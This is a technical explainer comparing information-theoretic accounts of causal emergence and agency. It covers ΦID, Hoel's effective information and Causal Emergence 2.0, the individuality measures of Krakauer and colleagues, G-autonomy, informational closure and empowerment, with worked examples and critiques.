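When no V suggests itself, the alternative is to solve for the pieces of ΦID and add up those that begin as synergy. Two parts give 16 pieces, but three give 324 and four give 27,556, so researchers reduce the system to two parts. For brain scans they have analysed pairs of regions. Pigozzi and Levin instead cut the whole system in two, as follows:

1. Calculate the mutual information between the neurons' activity at one step and at the next, for every pair of neurons.
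2. Treat these values as the strengths of links in a network, and divide the network where the links are weak. A standard technique from graph theory, the Fiedler vector, finds an approximate cut.
3. Average the activity within each half, which leaves two numbers per time step.
4. Calculate the mutual informations between the two halves now and the two halves later, and solve for the 16 pieces.

The last step needs 16 equations. Nine come from the mutual information between the present and the future, taking either half or the pair at each time. A redundancy formula supplies six more, three for what the present halves share about the future and three for what the later halves share about the present. The last equation fixes Red→Red, the information that both halves carry now and both carry later. In the version based on minimum mutual information, Red→Red is the smallest of the four mutual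 informations between a present half and a later half.

For continuous data, the calculation is much easier if all the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a multidimensional bell curve. The mutual information between two such variables depends only on their correlation ρ:

I(X;Y) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Unrelated variables have a mutual information of 0, a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats, and the value grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Pigozzi and Levin print the formula without its logarithm, presumably by mistake, since unrelated variables would then get a value of −½.

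### A small case, worked through

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) includes a model with two parts. Each part's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus fresh Gaussian noise. In this example, the noise is independent between the parts and equally strong in both. Once the system has settled, the correlations are as follows, where "both parts" means the sum of their values.

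| Predictor | Target | Correlation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | One later part | 0.588 | 0.212 |
| One part | Both later parts | 0.686 | 0.318 |
| Both parts | One later part | 0.686 | 0.318 |
| Both parts | Both later parts | 0.800 | 0.511 |

Under minimum mutual information, the emergence capacity is what both parts predict minus what the better single part predicts:

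0.511 − 0.318 = 0.193 nats.

Downward causation is the synergy between the present parts in predicting individual later parts. The two present parts together provide 0.318 nats of information about one later part, and either alone provides 0.212, so the synergy is 0.106 nats. The synergy is the same for the other later part, and the formula treats the two amounts as shared, so it counts them once. Downward causation is therefore 0.106 nats, and the remaining 0.087 nats are causal decoupling.

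Pigozzi and Levin report the sum of downward causation and decoupling, which they call Φʳ. Mediano and colleagues use almost the same name, Φᴿ, for a broader quantity that also includes information moving from one part to the other. In this example, the broader quantity is 0.299 nats and the sum is 0.193 nats. Published values of "Φʳ" are comparable only if the researchers calculated the same quantity.

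### How the redundancy formula changes the answer

Mediano and colleagues mostly use a different formula, Robin Ince's "common change in surprisal", which counts information as redundant only in observations where the sources shift the target's probability in the same direction. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues propose another rule in *Quantifying unique information* (2013), under which redundant and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. Rosas and colleagues suggest a way to avoid using redundancy. They define synergy as the most that any macro feature can predict about the future while being independent of each individual part. Current algorithms can calculate this only for small systems.

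All these rules and minimum mutual information give 1 bit of synergy for the XOR system. For two untouched coins, minimum mutual information and the approach of Rosas and colleagues give 1 bit, while Ince's formula and that of Bertschinger and colleagues give zero. The choice of rule does not always matter so much. Mediano and colleagues repeated their numerical examples with minimum mutual information, including a simulated brain and recordings of people's heartbeats and breathing, and report that all the results still held.

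It may matter more after a network has been cut in two, because the cut is chosen so that the halves share as little information as possible. The closer the halves are to independent, the more they resemble the untouched coins. If they are fully independent, minimum mutual information gives a score equal to the information that the less predictable half carries about its own next value, while the formulas of Ince and of Bertschinger and colleagues give zero. If each half's correlation with its own next value then rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the score under minimum mutual information rises from 0.51 to 0.83 nats, although the halves still do not interact.

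Pigozzi and Levin do not name their redundancy formula in their methods section. They checked whether their scores tracked autocorrelation, which is how closely activity resembles its own recent past. Scores and autocorrelation were significantly correlated in at most 6% of runs in any environment, about the rate expected by chance, so smoother activity alone probably does not explain their results.

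Splitting the capacity into downward causation and decoupling is less reliable than calculating the total. For the untouched coins, solving all 16 equations with minimum mutual information gives downward causation of −1 bit and decoupling of 2 bits. Rosas and colleagues state that this version of ΦID satisfies their assumptions, but those assumptions require 0 bits and 1 bit, respectively.

The problem arises because the formula compares only amounts of information. Each later coin carries 1 bit about the present pair, so the formula treats this as one shared bit and assigns it to Syn→Red. But each later coin depends on only one present coin, so the present pair has no synergistic information about either later coin alone. To cancel the bit, Syn→Un₁ and Syn→Un₂ must each be −1. The errors in downward causation and decoupling offset each other, so the total is still 1 bit.

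### What the shortcuts discard

The Gaussian formula detects only linear relationships. In the XOR system, the later left bit is uncorrelated with each present bit and with any weighted sum of the two. A Gaussian calculation therefore gives a score of zero to this system, whose true capacity is 1 bit, and also to the system whose parity persists. The usual method for continuous data thus misses the theory's simplest examples of causal emergence. Gaussian systems can still have synergy, as the worked case shows, but only the kind that comes from combining noisy, linear predictors.

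Neural activations are rarely Gaussian, so Pigozzi and Levin transformed each neuron's values to fit a bell curve. Afterwards, 28.53% of the neurons still failed a normality test that truly Gaussian data would fail about 5% of the time. Even if every neuron had passed, the joint distribution could have been far from Gaussian, because transforming each neuron separately leaves nonlinear relationships between neurons in place. For the boids, Rosas and colleagues used an estimator that assumes no particular distribution.

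Pigozzi and Levin lose more information by reducing 64 neurons to two averages, one for each half. If some neurons in a half become more active while others become equally less active, the average does not change and the calculation misses the pattern. It also misses any synergy among neurons in the same half. The averages can also appear synergistic when the neurons are not, for example if one neuron carries all the information about the future but each average reflects only some of it.

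The cut depends on the mutual information between pairs of neurons. Neurons related only through their parity have no pairwise mutual information, so the cut can separate them.

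## How does Hoel's account of causal emergence differ?

The unique-information account begins by dividing a system into parts, but Hoel's theory, the effective-information account, doesn't need to. It starts from a list of the states the whole system can be in and a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other in one step. Coarse-graining merges some of those states, which gives a shorter table. In this theory, causal emergence occurs when the causes in the shorter table are stronger than those in the full one.

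### Effective information

To measure how strong the causes in a table are, Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information. An experimenter sets the system to a state chosen at random, with every state equally likely, and sees which state comes next. If C is the state that the experimenter sets and E is the state that follows, then

EI = I(C;E) = H(E) − H(E|C), with p(c) = 1/n for each of the n states.

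A switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off has an effective information of 1 bit. A dial whose 256 settings reliably produce 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

Effective information is ordinary mutual information, calculated with the system's starting state set at random so that every state is equally likely. A recording of the system, by contrast, shows some states more often than others and may never show some of them. Setting the state at random also cuts any link between the starting state and outside influences, as in a randomised trial. In a recording, the operator's two coins predict 1 bit of their own future, but their effective information is zero because setting them does not affect what the operator does next.

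Effective information can fall short of its maximum, log₂ n, for two reasons. One state may lead to several different next states, which lowers the system's determinism:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n.

Or several states may lead to the same next state, which raises its degeneracy:

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

Both range from 0 to 1, and together they give the effective information:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

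When every state has its own unique successor, determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and effective information is at its maximum. Determinism and degeneracy are both 0 when every state leads to a completely random successor, and both 1 when all states lead to the same successor. Effective information is zero in these last two cases, because the experimenter's choice makes no difference to what happens next.

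Hoel calls determinism minus degeneracy the system's effectiveness. Merging states always reduces log₂ n, so a coarse description can have more effective information only if its effectiveness rises by enough to make up for the loss. This can happen even in a fully deterministic system. One of Hoel's examples is a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. So many of the network's 64 states lead to the same successors that its degeneracy is 0.59 and its effective information is only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. A coarser description with eight states has no degeneracy and 3 bits of effective information.

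### Three states that shuffle and one that stays

Hoel's simplest example has four states. A system in state 1, 2 or 3 moves to any of those three states with equal probability, and a system in state 4 always stays there.

If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so H(E) is 2 bits. Setting one of the shuffling states leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty about the next state, while setting state 4 leaves none. The experimenter sets a shuffling state three-quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

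Suppose we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one group. The coarse system then has two states, the group and state 4, and each always leads to itself. If we set the system to each state with probability 1/2, the effective information is 1 bit.

| | Four separate states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible EI, log₂ n | 2 | 1 |
| H(E) | 2 | 1 |
| H(E\|C) | 1.19 | 0 |
| Determinism | 0.41 | 1 |
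| Degeneracy | 0 | 0 |
| Effective information | 0.81 | 1 |

The coarse description wins by 0.19 bits, which is the amount of causal emergence in the original version of the theory.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing it with sending messages over a noisy line. Someone could use this system to communicate by setting its state and letting a receiver read the next one. If all four states serve as symbols, the sender attempts 2 bits per step, but the receiver cannot tell the first three symbols apart. If the sender uses only two symbols, "group" and "4", one bit gets through at every step without error. Claude Shannon showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably, and that a good code can approach it. The capacity here is 1 bit per step. Hoel regards a coarse description as a code that avoids errors by ignoring differences that have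 no reliable effect.

The two-group description's advantage grows with the number of shuffling states. With seven of them and one state that stays put, the detailed description has just over half a bit of effective information. That figure approaches zero as the number of shuffling states rises, while the two-group description stays at 1 bit.

### Agents at the strongest scale

Hoel applied the theory to agents in "Agent Above, Atom Below", an essay for a competition on how mindless physical laws could give rise to aims and intentions. The essay replies to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose that thirst makes someone reach for a glass. The thirst is fixed by the state of the person's neurons, and that state is already enough to produce the movement. Either every such movement has two complete causes, which seems extravagant, or the thirst has no causal power of its own.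 The same reasoning applies to neurons and the molecules that make them up, so all causal power seems to belong to the lowest level of physics. Beliefs, goals and agents would then be convenient summaries that never cause anything.

Hoel argues that causes can be stronger at a higher level even though the lower level fully determines the higher one. On this view, an agent exists at the scale where its causal relationships are strongest. Describing it atom by atom would be choosing the wrong causal model, much as treating all four states as separate symbols is choosing a bad code. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel says that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

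For example, Hoel (2026) points out in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that someone who knew the position and speed of every particle in a room could predict that a thermostat there would read 20 °C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, because countless others would have produced the same reading.

Whether this answers Kim depends on whether a cause must be necessary for its effect as well as sufficient. In the four-state system, being in state 2 guarantees that the next state will belong to the group, so state 2 is sufficient for the coarse effect, but it is not necessary, because state 1 or state 3 would also have led to the group. Kim's argument needs only sufficiency, because if the neural state is enough to move the arm, thirst contributes nothing further. Hoel's reply will persuade people who think that a cause must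 also be necessary, so that irrelevant detail disqualifies it. The calculation does not settle that dispute, since it compares detailed causes of detailed effects with coarse causes of coarse effects, while Kim's worry is about detailed causes of coarse effects, such as neurons that move an arm.

Larissa Albantakis, who developed the original theory with Hoel and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, later applied related ideas to agents. In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), she and her colleagues simulated an agent controlled by a small neural network. They used measures from integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness, to find the agent's boundary and the causes of its actions. The actions had a single cause only when the network was described at a macro scale. This example is closer to how people ordinarily talk about agency than a table of four states is, since people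 usually say that one agent did something, not that a dozen units each did part of it. The simulation shows that such agents are possible, but not how common they are, because the network was small and built for the purpose.

The evidence from living things is less direct. The review *Emergence* (2025) describes a study in which Klein and colleagues applied Hoel's measures to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species. The networks of multicellular organisms generally showed more causal emergence than those of single-celled ones. That fits the idea that evolution favours causally strong higher scales, but the study measured protein networks, not organisms pursuing goals.

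The essay also describes how the environment can enrich a network's causal structure. A network that only passes signals forward has a simple structure when studied by itself. If its outputs change the world and the world then changes its inputs, later activity can affect earlier units. In Hoel's example, some causal paths in Romeo's brain exist only because Romeo can act on his surroundings. Hoel connects these paths with purpose, which the theory of emergence does not require by itself.

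### Does the gain come from the system or the experimenter?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was unimpressed by what he called the "amazing discovery that scientific reductionism is false". In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel lists Aaronson among the critics of the rule that an experimenter must set every state equally often, along with Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022).

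The four-state example shows how much the rule matters. Setting the two groups equally often means setting state 4 half the time and each of the other three states one sixth of the time. An experimenter who uses those same proportions on the four separate states also gets 1 bit. An experimenter who instead sets all four states equally often, and merges them only when analysing the results, gets 0.81 bits for the two groups. In this example, the two descriptions get the same number of bits whenever the interventions match. By the data processing inequality, a coarse description of any system can never get more bits than the detailed one under matching interventions.

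Hoel does not dispute the arithmetic. The 2016 paper says that coarse-graining "warps" the distribution of interventions, and that this causes emergence. The disagreement is over whether the detailed description should have to use equal weights. A reductionist can reply that someone who knows all four states can set them in any proportion, including the one that gives 1 bit.

*Engineering Emergence* defends equal weights at every scale by appealing to scientific practice. Someone who tests a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by how many arrangements of atoms correspond to it. This is a good reason to give "up" and "down" equal weight, but it does not explain why someone who studies the atoms should give equal weight to every arrangement of them.

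Rosas and colleagues object to the same rule for a different reason. Effective information counts transitions that a system never makes in normal operation, so the score may be a poor guide to how the system actually behaves. Hoel replies that causation always concerns what would have happened otherwise. For example, if each device in a ring copies its neighbour and all of them hold a 1, nothing ever changes, so a recording gives a mutual information of zero. Yet each device completely determines the next, as switching one of them to 0 would show.

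Both sides have a point here, and Comolatti and Hoel (2025) partly concede this in *Consilience in Causation*. In their example, a friend promises to water a plant and forgets. The plant would have lived if the friend had watered it, or if the Queen of England had. If every possible intervention counts equally, the Queen's inaction caused the plant's death as much as the friend's did. Comolatti and Hoel therefore recommend "local" interventions, which consider only states close to the actual one, such as those that differ from it by a single bit. That seems sensible for a brain or a neural network, since most of its conceivable states will never occur, but someone must still decide which states count as close.

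Eberhardt and Lee raise a separate problem about what it means to set a coarse state. Raising total cholesterol, for example, has no single effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. Hoel's method defines setting a group as the average of setting each of its members, so it gives an answer even when the members have quite different effects. Someone who set the group by always choosing the same member could get a different result.

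The philosopher Joe Dewhurst has questioned whether effective information measures causation. Comolatti and Hoel describe this type of criticism as suggesting that the measure captures only "explanatory" causation. If this is right, a high score at the scale of beliefs and goals would show that talking about an agent explains the system well, but not that the agent has causal power that its atoms lack. The result would be much closer to Dennett's view of agency than to Hoel's claim that the agent description is really real.

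Causal emergence is also impossible in a system whose every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, since its effectiveness is already 1. The basic equations of classical mechanics describe such systems, which raises the question of whether emergence is possible in the physical world. Hoel answered in 2016 that nobody yet knows whether fundamental physics is like this, and that the theory would still help scientists choose a scale when the lowest level they can measure is noisy. He later added that a noiseless model would have to include the whole universe, and that nobody could then intervene from outside it.

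These answers support the theory's use in science better than they support the argument about atoms. A biologist can start from noisy neurons and find that groups of neurons have stronger causal relations. But showing that agents have stronger causal relations than their atoms would require a table of transitions for the atoms, which nobody has. And much of the noise in such a table might come from whatever the analyst left out.

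### A dozen measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel tested whether emergence is peculiar to effective information by looking for it in about a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. Several of the measures turned out to be the same formula under different names. They reported the work in a 2022 preprint, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, and published an expanded version in 2025.

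Nearly all of the measures combine two quantities, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, P(e|c). Necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when some other cause occurs instead. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed measuring a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect, which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Determinism and degeneracy are closely related to sufficiency and necessity, but use entropies in place of single probabilities.

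The main test system had 16 states in two groups of eight. Each state led only to states in the other group, so the system always alternated between the two. Comolatti and Hoel varied how random the transitions between individual states were and how much they overlapped, and compared each measure at the level of states and the level of groups. All the measures showed emergence in some conditions, most strongly when the state transitions were noisy or overlapping. When the state transitions were deterministic, causes were usually weaker at the group level. A second system, made of noisy logic gates, gave broadly similar results.

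The effect can be large. Suppose each state leads to any of the eight states in the other group with equal probability. A state then produces a particular successor with probability 0.125. Other causes, chosen at random, would produce that successor with probability 0.058, so Eells's measure is about 0.07. For the two groups it is 1, because each group always leads to the other and nothing else does. Effective information is 1 bit at both scales, so it shows no emergence here. This fits Comolatti and Hoel's finding that effective information was the most conservative of the measures they tried.

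Comolatti and Hoel repeated the calculations with three sets of interventions. The first set the system to every state equally often, the second only to nearby states, and the third to each state as often as it occurs in the system's long-run behaviour. Emergence appeared with each set, except when they measured causation by effective information with the long-run frequencies. In that case effective information is the same as mutual information, which on average never showed emergence. They argue that mutual information is not a proper measure of causation.

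The finding answers the suspicion that emergence depends on one formula. But it is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be, since the measures are all built from sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency tends to rise when states are merged because a broad effect is easier to guarantee than a narrow one. A dart thrower, for example, is more likely to hit the board than any particular number on it. Necessity can fall as effects become broader, so the gain isn't automatic, but much of it may come from requiring a less specific effect.

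### Causal Emergence 2.0

In 2025, Hoel proposed a new version of the theory that no longer uses effective information as the test. It scores each description by determinism minus degeneracy, without the factor log₂ n (the old effectiveness), or alternatively by sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. One reason for normalising in this way, according to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, is that raw effective information is hard to compare between descriptions that differ greatly in size.

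The new version also stops looking for a single winning scale. It follows a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one, merging states step by step, and credits each step with the amount it adds to the score. The four-state system has such a path:

1. With all four states separate, the score is 0.41.
2. Merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.58, a gain of 0.17.
3. Adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1, a further gain of 0.42.

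The total emergence is 0.59, most of it from the last step. This changes Hoel's answer to Kim. The original version picked only the scale with the most effective information, which suggested that the detailed level did nothing. Hoel now calls that result counterintuitive. In the new version, the detailed level still contributes 0.41 and the coarser levels add to it, so psychology and neurons could both contribute to what a person does.

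The choice of path is somewhat arbitrary. *Engineering Emergence*, by Abel Jansma and Hoel, avoids this choice by checking every possible way of merging the states. A description counts only if it scores higher than every more detailed description beneath it. Of the 14 ways to merge the states of the four-state system, four pass this test: the three that merge two of the shuffling states, and the one that merges all three. The descriptions that pass form what Jansma and Hoel call the system's "emergent hierarchy". In some systems the gains come mostly from very coarse descriptions, and in others from descriptions close to full detail. Jansma and Hoel also built systems in which only one coarse description out of hundreds contributes anything. They did this by arranging states in cycles that simplify only when the whole cycle is merged into one state.

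Jansma and Hoel connect this with agency by proposing that human freedom requires the psychological scale to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body. They worry that brain implants linking people with AI could undermine that. Their calculations are far from testing the proposal. They assumed that every transition probability was already known, and the largest systems they analysed had 40 states. Even a system with eight states allows 4,140 descriptions.

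Hoel says in *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, an essay for general readers, that the new version side-steps the debate over equal weights, because emergence now appears even when the interventions at the two scales match. That is true, but the reason is less reassuring than it sounds. With matching interventions, the entropy-based score is

determinism − degeneracy = I(C;E) / log₂ n.

The data processing inequality still prevents merging states from raising I(C;E), so any gain must come from dividing by a smaller log₂ n.

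In Hoel's own demonstration, eight states form two closed groups of four, and each state leads to any member of its own group with equal probability. Because the groups are the same size, setting all eight states equally often also sets both groups equally often. The effective information is 1 bit at either scale, so the original theory finds no emergence. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1 because the maximum possible is 3 bits for the eight states but only 1 bit for the two groups.

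Hoel then changes the system gradually until each state leads only to itself. Halfway there, the eight separate states have 1.45 bits of effective information and the two groups still have 1 bit, but the groups score higher, at 1 to 0.48. A coarse description can thus count as adding to a system's causal workings even when it gives an experimenter less information about what will happen next. Hoel could fairly answer that the new score measures how reliable causes are, not how much information they carry. But then the claim that the macro scale outperforms the micro scale is weaker than in the original theory, where the coarse description had to have more total bits despite having fewer states.

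The new version deals better with the cholesterol problem. Hoel accepts a coarse description only if it is consistent with the detailed one. To check this, he starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both scales, and rejects the coarse description if the probabilities ever differ. Merged states must then have the same coarse effects, so it no longer matters how an experimenter sets the group. *Engineering Emergence* drops this check, saying it made no significant difference to the results, but does not show the data. Eberhardt and Lee's objection therefore still applies to the method that examines every path.

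There is still no causal emergence in reversible physics under the new version. A system whose states each have one successor and one predecessor already scores 1, so no coarser description can improve the score.

### One system, two verdicts

The three systems below show that the effective-information and unique-information accounts can disagree completely, even when they use the same probabilities. The first two are the untouched coins and the pair of bits whose parity persists with probability 0.9. The third combines a copy of Hoel's four-state system with a coin that someone tosses at every step. Each system visits all its states equally often, and its transition table describes what would happen if an experimenter set its state.

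| System and grouping | EI in detail | EI when grouped | 2.0 score in detail | 2.0 score when grouped | Emergence capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched coins, grouped by whether they match | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistent parity, grouped by parity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Four-state part and fresh coin, grouped by whether the part is in state 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |

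The untouched coins have emergence capacity, but they have no emergence in either version of Hoel's theory, because each of their four states leads only to itself and no grouping could make those causes stronger.

The third system gives the opposite result. Grouping removes the shuffling and the irrelevant coin, so the system shows emergence under both of Hoel's versions. It shows none under the unique-information account, because the four-state part alone carries all the information the system has about its future.

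Hoel's two versions give different results for persistent parity, the standard example of causal decoupling in the unique-information account. Under the original effective-information account, no grouping of its states shows emergence. Hoel notes that when a table is symmetric, meaning that its rows are reorderings of one another and so are its columns, setting the states equally often already achieves the channel's capacity. A coarser description then cannot increase the effective information. Under version 2.0 there is emergence, though the number of bits is the same at both scales.

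The disagreements arise because emergence capacity compares a whole with its parts, while Hoel's account compares long lists of states with short ones. Renaming the states doesn't change Hoel's scores, which depend only on the transitions between states, but it can change emergence capacity, because each name gives the state of each part. For example, the two bits whose parity persists can be described instead by their parity and the left bit. The system still has the same four states and the same transitions, but the parity is now one of the parts and predicts its own future on its own, so the emergence capacity falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

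## What does an agent predict that its environment does not?

Neither account of causal emergence includes the system's surroundings, but other measures do. Let S be the agent's present state, E the present state of its environment, and S′ the agent's next state. Together, S and E give I(S,E;S′) bits of information about S′, but it is hard to decide how many of those bits to credit to the agent.

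### Two ways to assign the credit

The chain rule splits the total in two ways:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′|S)

I(S,E;S′) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′|E).

In the upper line, the agent's share is everything its own state predicts, and the environment's share is only what it adds to that prediction. The lower line reverses the order, so the agent's share is only what it adds to the environment's prediction.

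Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, build a theory of biological individuals from these terms. They want to recognise individuals without relying on membranes or reproduction, since most worker ants in many species never reproduce and a virus needs its host's machinery to do so. On their account, an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its past into its future. They define three quantities, each of which combines two of the pieces of PID:

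| Quantity | Formula | Pieces it contains | Where they expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organismal individuality, A* | I(S;S′) | Unique to the agent, redundant | Organisms well adapted to their surroundings |
| Colonial individuality, A | I(S;S′\|E) | Unique to the agent, synergistic | Microbes that regulate themselves by constant interaction with their surroundings |
| Environmental determination, nC | I(E;S′\|S) | Unique to the environment, synergistic | Vortices that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid |

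The biological labels are less precise than the formulas. In a preprint with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expected organisms to score high on A and communities of organisms to score high on A* − A.

### Four one-bit agents

An agent and an environment with one bit each are enough to show what these quantities measure. Consider four agents:

- The keeper holds on to its bit, so S′ = S.
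- The follower copies its environment, so S′ = E.
- The mixer combines the two bits, so S′ = S XOR E.
- The lockstep agent always matches its environment and keeps its state, so S = E = S′.

S and E are independent fair coin tosses for the keeper, the follower and the mixer, but in the lockstep case they are the same toss.

| Agent | Kind of information | A* | A | nC | I(E;S′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
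| Keeper | Unique to the agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower | Unique to the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixer | Synergistic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lockstep | Redundant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The conditional mutual information, A, is the same for the keeper and the mixer, even though the keeper's state predicts its future on its own and the mixer's state does so only when combined with the environment's state. A* separates those two but is the same for the keeper and the lockstep agent, even though the lockstep agent's environment predicts the agent's future as well as the agent does.

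Only the keeper predicts something that its environment does not. A* and A each contain the agent's unique information plus another piece, so the smaller of the two is an upper bound on the unique information, provided that no piece is negative. This bound is 1 bit for the keeper and 0 for the others, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a redundancy formula. However, the bound can be too high. If we treat a mixer and a lockstep agent, side by side, as one agent, both A* and A are 1 bit although neither component has any unique information.

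If the operator's decision counts as the two coins' environment, the coins behave like the lockstep agent and have a full bit of organismal individuality, although they only carry out the operator's decision.

Krakauer and colleagues simulated a graded version of these cases, with three settings for how strongly the agent's next state depends on its own state, on the environment, and on the two in combination. Turning up one setting at a time produces something like the keeper, the follower or the mixer. In one run, the environment also repeated its last state about 98% of the time. Agents that followed this environment closely scored high on organismal individuality and low on environmental determination. Krakauer and colleagues take this as a sign of adaptation, because information that used to come from the environment is now inside the agent.

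A weathervane would get the same result. If it copies the wind perfectly, and the wind changes with probability 0.018 at each step, the vane's current direction provides 0.87 bits of information about its next direction. The vane gets this high score because the wind is steady, although it does nothing to keep its direction.

### Autonomy as self-prediction

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, had already proposed a measure called G-autonomy, where the G stands for Clive Granger. An analyst fits one statistical model that predicts the agent's next state from the environment's past, and a second that also uses the agent's own past. The agent is G-autonomous if including its own past reduces the prediction errors. Its degree of G-autonomy is the logarithm of the first model's error variance divided by the second's. Seth tried the measure on a simulation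 of predators and prey.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, show that comparing prediction errors in this way amounts to calculating a conditional mutual information when the variables are Gaussian. By the same algebra, G-autonomy is A computed over longer histories, apart from a factor of two. It therefore shares A's weakness of adding synergy to unique information, which Rosas and colleagues object to.

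Linear models cannot capture the mixer's XOR, but they can still count synergy as autonomy. Suppose an agent's next state is the sum of its present state (variance 1), a push from the environment (variance 98), and noise (variance 1). The agent's present state alone predicts only 0.007 bits of its next state, because the push causes most of the variation. When the push is known, the present state predicts 0.5 bits, which makes the agent look far more autonomous than it does when judged by its present state alone.

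G-autonomy also depends on which variables the analyst groups together. Suppose two devices swap bits at every step. Each device's next state comes entirely from the other, so neither is autonomous, but the pair's next state comes entirely from within the pair. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the measure to groups of variables to detect this kind of joint autonomy.

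In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth applied the idea to emergence. A macro feature is G-emergent if it both depends on the parts and is autonomous from them. Seth tested this on simulated flocks, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* adds that the flock's centre of mass helped predict the individual birds.

The two requirements conflict if the predictions are perfect, because a supervenient feature such as the flock's centre adds nothing to the record of the birds, so its autonomy is zero. A positive score must come from something the statistical model leaves out, such as nonlinear relationships or a longer memory. G-emergence is therefore best understood as measuring how much a macro feature helps someone with limited tools make predictions, which is close to the usual idea of weak emergence.

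*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports that the centre of mass of non-interacting random walkers passes the Ψ test, like the head count of ten untouched coins. The paper concludes that a positive Ψ can reflect autonomy rather than any higher-order mechanism, and that the size of Ψ does not measure how much of either is present.

In a working paper later published as *Autonomy* (2008), Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues measure autonomy by how much information a system's present state adds about its next state once the environment's history is known. They say this works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and using the mutual information between the system's present and next states, I(S;S′).

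Suppose someone decides each evening when to get up and sets an alarm for that time. The alarm setting predicts perfectly when the person will get up, so anyone who knows it learns nothing more from the person's decision. Conditioning on the environment, which includes the alarm, would therefore credit the alarm with the person's choice. If a prison guard instead set the alarm and told the prisoner the time, the recorded data could be exactly the same, but the credit should go to the guard. We therefore have to know who controls whom before we can choose the right formula.

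### Closed without being cut off

A system is informationally closed if nC is zero, which means that the environment adds nothing about the system's next state for someone who knows its present state. The keeper is closed because it ignores its environment. The lockstep agent is closed for a more interesting reason: its environment does predict its future, but the agent already holds that information. The difference between the two is called non-trivial informational closure (NTIC):

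NTIC = I(E;S′) − I(E;S′|S) = A* − A.

In terms of PID, this is redundancy minus synergy. It is 1 for the lockstep agent, 0 for the keeper and the follower, and −1 for the mixer. The 2014 preprint says a high value indicates "complex synergistic relationships" with the environment, but synergy lowers the value, as the mixer shows. The 2020 version instead interprets it as how much a system encodes about its environment innately rather than through ongoing interaction.

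A closed system can still be causally affected by its environment. A shore animal that has learned the tides still gets wet, but if its internal state already predicts the tide, the water gives it no new information. This example fits an agent with a model of its world, but a system can also score above zero without a model. The operator's coins have an NTIC of 1 bit, and the weathervane has 0.87 bits.

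Chang and colleagues, as summarised by Rosas and colleagues, apply NTIC to macro features. The feature must be a function of the agent's state alone, the environment must carry information about the feature's future, and the feature's present value must contain everything that the agent and environment together predict about that future. This resembles causal decoupling, but with an agent and its environment in place of a whole and its parts.

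Biologists have begun to use informational closure to classify cells. *Community First Theory* studies genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. In some series of recordings, the population formed two groups, cells coupled to others and cells that were informationally closed. In other series, the groups were coupled cells and independent cells. Which two groups formed affected how faithfully later generations inherited the cells' way of moving.

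### From prediction to influence

Agents also change their surroundings. Transfer entropy measures how much one process adds to the prediction of another, so for an agent's effect on its environment it is

T(S→E) = I(S;E′|E),

where E′ is the environment's next state. The reverse quantity, from environment to agent, is the nC of Krakauer and colleagues.

Like other measures of prediction, transfer entropy from one variable to another can be positive even if the first does not influence the second. Adding a barometer's readings to past rainfall data improves a forecast of rain, but moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

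Empowerment avoids this problem by asking what would happen if the agent acted differently. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. For a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, followed by an observation Oₙ, it is

empowerment = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ;Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. This is the capacity of a channel whose input is the agent's actions and whose output is what the agent later observes.

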